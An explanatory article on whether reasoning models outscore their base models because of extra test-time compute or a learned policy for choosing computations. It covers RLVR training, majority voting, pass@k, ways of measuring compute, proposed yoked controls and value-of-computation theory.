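# Do Reasoning Models Gain from More Computation or from Choosing Their Computation?

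## Two explanations of why reasoning models score higher

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, often thousands of words, before answering. OpenAI introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models score far higher than the models developers trained them from, especially in mathematics, programming and science. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an openly released reasoning model. It reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during one training run.

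Researchers disagree about why reasoning models score higher. Longer answers use more computation, which may raise accuracy by itself. If so, a simple script that queries the older model many times and picks the most common answer should produce a similar gain. Alternatively, training may have taught the reasoning model to choose well what to work out next, which repeated querying would not do for the older model.

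### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, so the token count roughly measures the computation used. Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to a different solution on each try.

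Every token the model writes becomes input for the later ones, so the text serves as working memory. If a model must give the product of 17 × 24 immediately, it has to get the whole answer right in its first few tokens. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add them. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Ordinary models also produce short ones, for instance when the prompt includes "Let's think step by step".

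Developers build these systems in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out for a general reader. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an immense collection of examples, and the result is a base model. Post-training then adapts it. (Researchers also use "base model" more loosely, for whichever model their reasoning training started from, even one that already reasons at length. Any comparison has to specify which kind it used.)

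The post-training method behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models relied on a second model that estimated how much people would like a response. RLVR puts a checking program in its place. The model attempts a problem several times, the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of successful attempts become more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. DeepSeek-AI sampled sixteen attempts per question and weighted attempt *i* by

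$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four right answers among the sixteen, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, nothing distinguishes one from another and the question teaches the model nothing. Apart from a requirement to put the reasoning between tags, the reward ignores how the model reached its answer.

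DeepSeek-AI applied this procedure to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a purely pretrained model, for 10,400 training steps and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As accuracy rose during training, the model's answers grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. The model also began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and change its approach. Training therefore changed both how much the model computes and what it computes, so the accuracy curve alone is not enough to tell which change raised accuracy.

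### Spending more by a fixed rule

A fixed procedure spends computation by a rule that someone has set in advance. The best known is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced as "self-consistency": sample several independent solutions and return the most common final answer,

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

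If seven of sixteen solutions end in 42, five in 36 and four in various other numbers, voting returns 42, because the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that is right only 30% of the time and explains that the right answer still gets the most votes as long as the wrong ones are scattered. The book also cites a gain from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on school-level word problems with 40 samples. But when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding votes makes voting more likely to return the wrong answer.

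Best-of-N samples N solutions and returns the one that a scorer or checker ranks highest, instead of choosing by count. For example, a system might write sixteen programs and submit whichever passes the most tests. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions in which the scorer is itself a trained model, so part of the method is learned. The number of samples is still fixed at N for every problem.

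The third term, pass@k, names a measure: the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. One right solution among sixteen counts as a full success at pass@16, even if the other fifteen agree on a wrong answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it by drawing n samples, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

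The measure assumes that someone can recognise the correct sample. This is realistic for code with a thorough test suite, but usually not for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows yet.

Fixed procedures such as voting and re-ranking raise the scores of both reasoning models and ordinary ones, sometimes by a wide margin. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reports that the model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scorer re-ranked 1,000 samples.

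### What each explanation predicts

The compute explanation is that reasoning models do better because they use more test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leans toward this explanation when it credits recent progress to techniques that let systems use more computing power on intermediate steps. A curve in OpenAI's announcement also supports it, showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rises smoothly as test-time compute increases.

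According to the agency explanation, reasoning models score higher because they have learned a policy that chooses which computation to do next and when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and here it maps the text so far to the next token. "Chooses" means only that training has tuned the continuation to the text so far. OpenAI describes o1 this way, saying that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the result implicit search, since the search takes place in the chain of thought rather than in a separate program.

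Giving the base model the same amount of compute, but using it according to a fixed procedure such as drawing independent samples, would test the two explanations. If the compute explanation is right, most of the gap should close. If the agency explanation is right, a gap should remain, because the model generates each sample without information from the others. That gap should be widest on problems where an early result should change the model's next step.

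One much-cited comparison supports agency, but less strongly than it appears to. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the ordinary model GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, the finished successor to R1-Zero, solved 61.8% with 8,793. When DeepSeek-AI had GPT-4o vote over sixteen samples, which takes more tokens in total than R1 used, its solve rate hardly changed. On AIME, 64 votes raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single sample. But R1 was not built from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME with one sample. That is about 30 points above GPT-4o without R1's long reasoning, compared with R1's lead of about 70.

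*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) avoids the mismatch by voting over 32 samples from the base models themselves. On factual recall questions, voting brought marginal gains while reinforcement learning brought large ones, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Voting failed where the true answer was not the most common one. Recalling a fact leaves little room for choosing a sequence of computations, so training can evidently beat voting for other reasons. A reasoning model that outscores its base model with voting is therefore not yet evidence that training taught it to choose its computations well.

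### Gwern's argument and Barak's reply

The idea that choosing computations improves even plain question answering is older than reasoning models. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used it to argue against a proposal from AI safety to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave all action to people, and to avoid "agent AIs", which act on their own. Google Maps, which suggests routes but does not drive, was an example of a tool. Gwern's objection is partly economic, since customers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Gwern also argues that agents will be better at answering questions, because the learning methods that control actions in the world can also control an AI's own computation.

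The essay lists the choices a network can make within a single computation: which parts of its input to work on, which intermediate results to store and look up again, and how long to compute before answering. These choices help because information is unevenly distributed. Most parts of most problems are easy, and effort on them is largely wasted. Gwern cites an old result in statistics that if researchers examine a trial's data as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need.

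This notion of action is broad enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. The transformer networks behind today's language models all have attention before any reinforcement learning begins, so a base model is already partly an agent in Gwern's sense. The question about reasoning models concerns the further choices that reinforcement learning adds to the written chain.

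Gwern also offers a short proof that agents cannot do worse than tools. An agent can decline to take any action other than communicating, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool where actions do not help and can beat it where they do. The proof requires enough data for the agent to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also concedes that training may take much more computation.

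The proof applies fairly well to chains of thought. A single long chain could contain sixteen attempts and a tally, so the best possible policy for writing chains should do about as well as voting with the same number of tokens, or better. The comparison is approximate because attempts within one chain influence each other, unlike independent samples. However, RLVR produces a particular policy from a finite set of problems, and Gwern's conditions identify where that policy may fall short of the best one. The proof also does not establish how large the advantage is.

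The opposing view comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. His *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares a pretrained model to a forklift, which gives its driver great strength but has no aims of its own. Replying to Gwern in a May 2023 comment, Barak saw the matter as one of specialisation, with prediction on static data hard to beat for turning computation into intelligence. He did not dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them. He argued that large-scale training takes trillions of learning steps, too many to get by having a model act and then wait for a reward. He described even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as a next-token predictor, which took 99.9% of the training computation, plus a light "adapter" that made it a chatbot.

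Barak wrote more than a year before o1, and his percentage is a share of cost, which need not match the share of a score. Reinforcement learning multiplied R1-Zero's AIME accuracy by five in 10,400 steps. But DeepSeek-AI's experience supports him on one point, that reinforcement learning needed a capable base model. The company's early attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model the same way produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and it succeeded only with larger base models. Gwern makes a similar point, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

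The two positions are largely compatible because Barak's claim is about computation during training, while the compute explanation is about computation when the model answers. Someone can accept that pre-training supplied nearly all of a model's competence and still ask whether repetition or choice turns it into right answers.

### Next step, stopping point, division of effort

A learned policy may choose which step to take next, when to stop, and how to divide computation among problems. A policy that does one of these well may not do the others well.

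Halfway through a proof, a model might continue, check the last line, try a small case or start again. Such choices are rare at the level of tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four reinforcement-trained versions of them and found that the trained version ranked a different token first at only 1–4% of positions. The base model was uncertain at most of these positions, and it had ranked the trained version's top token about second on average.

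Reasoning for too long can lower a model's accuracy as well as waste tokens, while stopping too early leaves errors uncorrected. When *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME peaked at 12,000 and then declined. Plain RLVR does little to teach a model when to stop. Gwern remarks in a footnote that a network that learns only to reduce its errors will spend as long as it can on every problem, so the designer has to penalize each additional round of computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward contains no such penalty, and only a cap on length limits the answer.

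Dividing effort means spreading one budget over a whole set of problems. A model that meets the problems one at a time cannot compare them, so it divides its effort only by when it stops on each. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and DeepSeek-AI suspect that this gap would widen if training took the token budget into account. Voting over sixteen samples makes sixteen attempts at every problem, however hard it is. With the same average computation per problem, a reasoning model could therefore score higher than voting just by dividing its effort better, even if none of its reasoning steps were better.

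### An invented example

Suppose a base model solves 40% of a hundred problems with one sample and 60% by voting over sixteen samples, while a reasoning model using as many tokens as the sixteen samples solves 80%. Voting, a fixed procedure, then accounts for twenty points of the forty-point difference between the single sample and the reasoning model.

A simple mixture of 100 problems produces the first two figures. On sixty of them, the base model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers vary. On the other forty, it is right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. A single sample solves 36 + 4 = 40 problems on average. Voting solves nearly all of the sixty and almost none of the forty, and a thousand votes would do no better than sixteen. But on a hard problem, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so pass@16 for the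 whole set is near 93%. Best-of-16 with a perfect checker would beat the reasoning model. So the twenty points attributed to "spending" depend on the choice of voting, and another fixed procedure would give a different split.

The model's choice of computation may explain the other twenty. It may check the tempting answer in its chain of thought, find that it is wrong, and try another approach. But three other explanations would also account for the score.

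Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each uses the result of the last. Sixteen 1,000-token samples combined by a vote use about as many tokens as one 16,000-token chain, but the chain can be sixteen times as deep. If a problem needs 3,000 dependent steps, none of the sixteen samples can solve it. A fixed loop that keeps extending earlier work also adds depth, so depth does not require a learned policy. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a loop that alternates reasoning with summaries and found that using computation for more depth worked better than using it for a sixteen-way vote. This held for both the original Qwen3 model and the version trained to use the loop.

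The individual steps may also have become more reliable. If a solution has twenty steps and any error makes it wrong, a model that gets each step right 95.5% of the time will get the whole solution right about 40% of the time. At 98.9% per step, it will do so about 80% of the time. An improvement of less than four percentage points per step doubles the score, even if the number and order of the steps stay the same.

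Finally, perhaps the base model can already reason at length once it has begun in the right style, and reinforcement learning mainly makes that beginning more likely. The model would then be choosing its computation only in a limited sense, because it would make the same choice on every problem. This concern is greatest for base models whose pre-training text may include the output of earlier reasoning models. To exclude that source, DeepSeek-AI ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. The base model cannot have copied its style from o1 or its successors, but it could still have learned one from worked solutions by people. If adding a stock opening phrase to the base model's answers produced the same twenty-point gain, that gain would no longer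 support the agency explanation.

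## What a fair comparison at equal compute must hold fixed

One chain of 16,000 tokens has more serial depth than sixteen samples of 1,000 tokens, and it also needs more arithmetic and far more memory traffic. The researcher's choice of compute measure can therefore decide which approach does better. Factors unrelated to the amount of compute, such as the scoring rule or the starting weights, can also favour one approach.

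### Samples, tokens, arithmetic and time

Counting samples is the simplest way to measure compute. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) defends it by arguing that, for one model on one task, the amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of samples. That is reasonable when the samples have similar lengths. It fails for reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1's answers in the comparison above averaged twelve times as many tokens as GPT-4o's.

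Counting generated tokens corrects for differences in output length. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts every token a method makes the model write, including critiques and discarded drafts, and avoids elapsed time because it depends on the hardware and on how many requests a machine handles at once. The count should use the tokens the model actually generates, which can differ from the number the prompt requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked to reason in 256, and 735 when allowed 1,024.

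Tokens do not all cost the same, however. To produce one, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and attention also compares the new token with every earlier one. The first cost is constant, while the second grows as the chain gets longer. The chip must also fetch stored data about all the earlier tokens from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combine these costs. With a short prompt, their formula for *N* chains of *L* tokens reduces to

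$$C \approx \underbrace{2PNL}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{rDNL^2}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{I\,DNL^2}_{\text{memory traffic}},$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of values the model stores per token, *r* the number of attention heads that share each stored value, and *I* the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

This example uses a model with 32 billion parameters and 131,000 stored values per token, roughly the size of Qwen3-32B, with *r* = 8 and *I* = 300. In units of 10¹⁵ operations, the weights require 1.02 for the long chain and 1.02 for the sixteen samples combined. Attention adds 0.27 for the chain and 0.02 for the samples, so the chain needs 24% more arithmetic. Memory traffic adds the equivalent of 10.1 for the chain and 0.6 for the samples, which brings the chain's total to nearly seven times that of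 the samples.

Suppose the long chain solves 70% of a set of problems, while voting over short samples improves slowly with more samples. The scores in this table are invented, but the sample counts follow from the formula.

| Measure of compute | Short samples that cost as much as the chain | Score with voting | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 1 | 45% | Chain |
| Generated tokens | 16 | 64% | Chain |
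| Arithmetic | 20 | 66% | Chain |
| Arithmetic and memory traffic | 109 | 73% | Voting |

The choice of measure matters here because voting is still improving at sixteen samples. In the earlier example, voting could not get past 60%, so the reasoning model would win by every measure in the table. Researchers can therefore check whether the result depends on the measure by plotting voting's accuracy over a wide range of sample counts.

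The way compute is measured can also change the result of a comparison between models of different sizes. If compute is parameters times tokens, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model use about as much as 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter one, which Sadhukhan and colleagues consider enough for most tasks. Under a measure that grows with the square of length, the same budget allows only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model.

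Comparing methods by elapsed time favours voting, because independent samples can run in parallel. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports both total tokens and "sequential tokens", the length of the longest chain. Sequential tokens measure serial depth and give a minimum running time that does not depend on the machine. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks the method for each question with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting penalties for tokens and seconds. With low penalties, it often picked beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising after every step. As the penalties rose, it switched to methods that used fewer tokens or less time.

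Generated tokens are a sensible default measure of compute for testing whether a model chooses its computation well, if the study also reports serial depth. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares methods in dollars, which may matter most to a customer, but prices also reflect business decisions.

### Mismatches and whom they favour

Scoring the base model by pass@k and the reasoning model by a single answer favours the base model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a program that guesses at random would have a pass@1000 of 63%, the chance that at least one of its 1,000 guesses is right. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

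Marking unfinished answers as wrong favours whichever side writes less, usually the base model. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, capped single models at various lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero below the length a solution needs, rose steeply around it and then levelled off. They fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}},$$

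where *g* is the cap, *p*ₘₐₓ the accuracy with unlimited room, κ the steepness and *g*₀ roughly the median length of a solution. A cap just below *g*₀ can make a capable model look incapable. The same study compared voting with debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers, and charged the tokens they read to the same window. Voting did at least as well in 93% of 980 settings, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the window was large.

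A common remedy is to interrupt the reasoning at the token cap and ask for a final answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this when comparing a model's long reasoning with its short answers, setting the cap slightly below the short answers' average length. This recovers some answers, but a uniform cap still prevents the model from using tokens saved on easy problems for hard ones. A test of how well a model allocates tokens should match the two sides' average token use over the whole problem set and let each side's use vary from problem to problem.

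A reasoning model can build on its earlier steps, which gives it an advantage over voting, but token caps can exaggerate that advantage. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent samples with a loop in which each attempt builds on the previous ones. The loop won in 43 of 45 settings. In the setting with the largest gap, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones. The comparison matched compute by capping every attempt at 4,096 tokens. An independent sample that reaches the cap is wasted, but the next attempt in a loop can pick up the unfinished work. Part of the 47-point gap may therefore come from having room to finish rather than from using tokens better.

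If the two sides start from different weights, as in DeepSeek-AI's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o, the comparison favours the side that began with the stronger model. Both sides should therefore start from the same base model. Even then, reinforcement learning changes the weights and may make individual steps more reliable, so separating that effect from better choices of computation requires a further control.

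Leaving out training compute favours the reasoning model. Suppose its reinforcement learning used as much compute as generating 100 million samples. Spread over a million questions, that compute would give the base model 100 extra samples per question, but over a billion questions it would give only a tenth of a sample. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) similarly counts pre-training compute along with the compute for repeated sampling. A developer deciding what to build should include training compute. It matters less for explaining why a finished model scores higher, because that question is about what the model does with its tokens.

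### Dividing a fixed budget

Modern research on how to spend a fixed test-time budget largely began in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave PaLM 2-S*, an ordinary Google model, competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They spent the budget either on a search guided by a scorer trained to rate individual steps, or on having a version of the model fine-tuned for the purpose revise its own answers. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, found the best method for each level on half of the problems, and tested it on the other half.

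Choosing the method according to problem difficulty roughly equalled or beat best-of-N with up to four times less compute. Search used 16 generations instead of 64, and revision used 64 instead of 256. Easy problems did best when the whole budget went to successive revisions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems. Dividing the budget well can therefore raise accuracy even if the model doesn't choose the division.

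The reported saving leaves out the compute used to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem for this, 128 times the 16 generations they then used, and acknowledged that they left it out for simplicity. Huang and colleagues replaced the samples with a small network that predicts from the question how likely each method is to succeed. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026), on neural networks that solve optimisation problems, also includes a measurement that uses 500 samples per problem to decide how to divide a budget averaging 100 per problem. The paper therefore treats the result as the room for improvement, not as the score of a usable method.

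Many later methods simply gave harder problems more attempts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 that do so among 221 papers on dividing compute, and showed why the rule can fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then after *k* attempts one more adds

$$\Delta(p,k) = p(1-p)^k$$

to the chance of having solved the problem. For a problem with *p* = 0.5, the sixth attempt adds 1.6 percentage points. For one with *p* = 0.01, even the first adds only 1. The best division therefore gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty and may give none to the hardest. "Harder gets more" works well only when the budget is large enough for most problems to be within reach.

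With a reliable checker, attempts can stop as soon as a problem is solved. If nothing distinguishes the unsolved problems in advance, the best policy is to attempt them in turn. Bae tested three more sophisticated policies, and none did better without prior information. Given a related model's past success rates on the same problems, one of them raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Choosing well thus depends on knowing something about the problem. A reasoning model has such information in the question and in its own unfinished work, which a script that counts votes does not use. However, Bae's analysis covers only whole attempts, not how to allocate compute within one.

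Researchers have also become stricter about counting compute. Mirzaei, for example, counts every call, compares each method with repeated sampling at that method's measured compute, and never gives the correct answer to a method that controls when it stops.

### A series of controls

Comparing a reasoning model only with voting changes several things at once. A series of procedures that use the same average number of tokens can introduce these changes gradually. The scores below are again invented, starting at 60% and ending at 80% as in the earlier example.

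| Procedure | Weights | How it spends its tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Base model | The same number of independent samples for every problem | 60% |
| Voting with early stopping | Base model | Independent samples until enough of them agree | 64% |
| Fixed loop | Base model | Successive attempts that build on one another, until two in a row agree | 70% |
| Yoked control | Reasoning model | A schedule recorded on another problem | 77% |
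| Learned policy | Reasoning model | Its own schedule | 80% |

Early stopping shows how much a simple rule for dividing effort can achieve without training. In *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), one such rule, called DSC, matched the accuracy of a 32-sample vote with 69.4% less arithmetic. The reduction was 75.0% on the easier MATH problems and 54.4% on AIME, where samples take longer to agree. Anyone who credits a reasoning model with dividing its effort well should first show that it beats such a rule.

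The fixed loop adds serial depth and the chance to reuse earlier work. It should run to the same average depth as the reasoning model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple version that blocks the model from ending its reasoning and appends "Wait" a set number of times. The loop in this series has to be the best one available, because a bad loop would make depth look less valuable than it is. Snell's revision model, for example, turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones until it was given a way to select among its revisions.

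The yoked control differs from the fixed loop in using the trained weights and the reasoning model's typical schedule. Its seven-point gain over the loop could come from more reliable steps, a better general schedule, or both. Running the fixed loop with the trained weights too would help separate these effects. The learned policy scores three points higher than the yoked control, which measures how much the model gains by fitting its schedule to the problem. This gain is the closest to the agency explanation.

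These amounts depend partly on the order of the steps, since depth may help a model more when its individual reasoning steps are reliable. The choice of compute measure matters most when comparing early stopping with the loop, because the loop replaces many short chains with long ones. The loop, the yoked control and the learned policy can all produce chains of similar length, so they should use similar amounts of compute by any measure.

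*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) has a shorter series of the same kind. It tests, in order, a single answer, repeated attempts with a trained scorer, a single attempt with a controller that picks tools and strategies, and the last two combined. It has no yoked control.

### How a yoked control would work

The name comes from experiments on animal learning, in which one animal's behaviour determines when both it and a partner receive a reward or a shock. The partner has the same experience without controlling it. For a reasoning model, the experimenter would record a schedule for each problem, listing how many tokens the model used and when it checked a step, started over or stopped. Suppose that on problem A it checked its work after 2,000 tokens, changed approach after 3,500 and stopped at 6,000. A program would then make the model do the same on problem B by inserting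 phrases such as "let me check that" at the same points and asking for an answer at 6,000 tokens. If every schedule goes to exactly one other problem, the model uses the same total number of tokens with the reassigned schedules as with its own.

The schedule has to come from a different problem because its length alone carries information. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) capped its baseline on each question at the average length its own method used on that question. As the paper points out, this gives the baseline information about how hard the question is. The baseline is therefore hard to beat, but it already benefits from the method's choice of length, which a yoked control should remove.

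Pairing problems at random disrupts both how the model divides its effort among problems and when it makes each move. Pairing problems on which the model used similar numbers of tokens disrupts only the timing. If random pairing lowered accuracy much more than this second method, most of the benefit would come from adjusting how long the model works on each problem.

Inserted phrases could also lower accuracy merely by interrupting the model. To measure that effect, the experimenter could replay a schedule from another attempt at the same problem. Any loss in accuracy would come mostly from the interruption, and only a further loss with a schedule from a different problem would count as evidence of good choices. Even if accuracy fell no further, that would not fully rule out the agency explanation, because a schedule sets when the model tries a new approach, but the model would still choose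 which one.

No published study appears to have run a yoked control on a reasoning model. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, proposes a similar control for systems that start work before a user has finished speaking, which replays the recorded jobs but delays their start. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) ran a looser version on diffusion language models, which fill in text over repeated passes. It compared adaptive policies with random schedules that took the same average number of passes.

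The closest experiment is in *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). Its system writes programs in four phases (planning, decomposing, implementing and refining) and divides a budget among them. A language model estimates how much each phase would gain from more money, and a solver computes the best split. On 60 tasks, the system scored 0.543 with each task's own estimates and 0.527 with estimates from another task, a small but statistically significant loss (*p* = 0.018). With each task's own estimates assigned to the wrong phases, it scored 0.517. The total budget still depended on the task's own usual cost, so swapping estimates between tasks tested only the split among phases.

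On the full set of 150 tasks, the system also beat a fixed split equal to its own average, by 0.526 to 0.505. But another fixed split, based on what each phase spent with no spending limit, scored 0.529, which was statistically indistinguishable from the adaptive system's score. A second version of the system did slightly better, at 0.540. A policy that beats a shuffled schedule therefore may not beat the best fixed one, so an experiment on a reasoning model would need both comparisons.

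## Theory: what choosing the next computation can buy at a fixed budget

Theory puts an upper bound on how much any policy can gain by choosing its computations well, and it shows which of those gains need a trained policy and which a short script could achieve. Much of this theory is older than language models, because chess programs also have to decide whether to search further or move.

### The value of a computation

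In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of computing. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, spell out what this includes. Let *b* be everything the system has worked out so far, and *U(b)* its chance of being right if it answers now. The value of doing computation *c* next is

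$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(b_{\text{end}})\big] - U(b) - \mathbb{E}[K],$$

where *b*ₑₙ𝒹 is the state in which the system finally answers, after doing *c* and then continuing in the best possible way. *K* is the total cost of *c* and everything after it, in the same units as *U*.

Answering now is worth *U(b)*, while doing *c* and continuing has a net value of *U(b)* + VOC(*c*, *b*). The best policy therefore does the computation with the highest VOC until no computation has a positive VOC, then answers. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of pointless computation, those that take more time than they are worth and those that cannot change the decision.

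The rule also limits how long a system should think. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If a system is 60% sure of its answer, perfect information is worth 40 percentage points. If the penalty for each step is one point, the best policy takes at most 40 steps on average, although single runs can be longer.

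The exact value of a computation is usually impractical to calculate, because it depends on everything the system might do later. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Hay and colleagues show that this one-step rule tends to stop computation too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

For example, suppose a system answers a two-choice question by majority vote, and each sample is independently right 60% of the time. A second sample alone leaves accuracy at 60%, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so the one-step rule stops after one sample. Yet a majority of three samples is right 64.8% of the time. The system needs the third sample only when the first two disagree, so it gains 4.8 points from an average of 1.48 extra samples. This is worthwhile whenever the compute for one sample is valued at less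 than about 3.2 points of accuracy.

Learning can replace part of the calculation. Callaway and colleagues tested this on a yes-or-no prediction in which a program could take up to 29 noisy observations before answering. Their policy estimated the value of another observation from two easily computed quantities, the one-step value and the value of perfect information, with weights learned from experience. It scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy and on average 20.3% above the one-step rule. They could calculate the best policy exactly for this problem by working backwards from the last observation, but learning is useful when a problem is too large for that.

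Deciding what to compute also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that finding the best computation for every decision is seldom useful, because this can be harder than the original problem. They propose looking instead for the best program a given machine can run. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model is roughly a search of this kind. Most of the computation needed to learn what to do next happens during training, and the trained model then chooses its next step simply by generating the next token.

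Hay and colleagues score a policy by the expected quality of its final decision minus a fixed penalty per computation. A training reward of 1 for a right answer, minus a small penalty per token, has the same form. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to training language models. Without a penalty per token, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, an ideal reasoner has no reason to stop while more thinking might improve its answer.

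### One hundred problems and 250 units

When a fixed budget covers many problems, spending a unit of computation on one of them means giving up what that unit could have gained on another. That forgone gain is the unit's cost. For independent attempts with a known success probability *p*, Bae gives the standard solution. With *r* = −ln(1 − *p*), the best number of attempts is

$$k^* = \max\left(0, \frac{\ln(r/\lambda)}{r}\right),$$

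where λ is the gain from one more attempt at the point where the budget runs out. If λ is 0.05, a problem with a 90% success rate gets about 1.7 attempts, one with 50% gets 3.8, and one with 10% gets 7.1. A problem with 5% gets only 0.5, because the attempts would gain more elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the system knows the success rates, but often nobody knows them in advance. Suppose 100 problems all look alike, but 50 need one unit of computation and the other 50 need four. The total budget is 250 units, and a checker can tell when a problem is solved.

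| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Equal split, two or three units per problem | 50 |
| Four units for 50 problems picked at random, one unit for the rest | 75 on average |
| Work on each problem until the checker accepts an answer | 100 |

The equal split wastes units on every problem, because it gives easy ones more than they need and hard ones too little to solve them. The random uneven split wastes less without using any information about the problems. Stopping at success solves everything, because the easy problems take 50 units and the hard ones 200. Only half of its 50-problem advantage over the equal split comes from reacting to results, so comparing it with the equal split alone would make adaptation look twice as useful as it is.

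The equal split's one advantage is that it guards against bad luck. If the uneven split gave one unit to every hard problem, it too would solve only 50 problems. *AdaBoN* (2025), a paper on dividing samples among prompts, similarly notes that an equal split has the best worst case among splits that ignore results. In its example, two prompts share 50 samples and the highest possible total reward is 2. The equal split earns 1.72 on average, while a rule that tries both prompts and then divides the remaining samples according to the results earns 1.87.

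In the 100-problem example, the one-step rule would abandon all 50 hard problems. A problem still unsolved after one unit must be hard, and one more unit is not enough to solve it, so the rule assigns no value to continuing. A policy that plans three units ahead would solve them.

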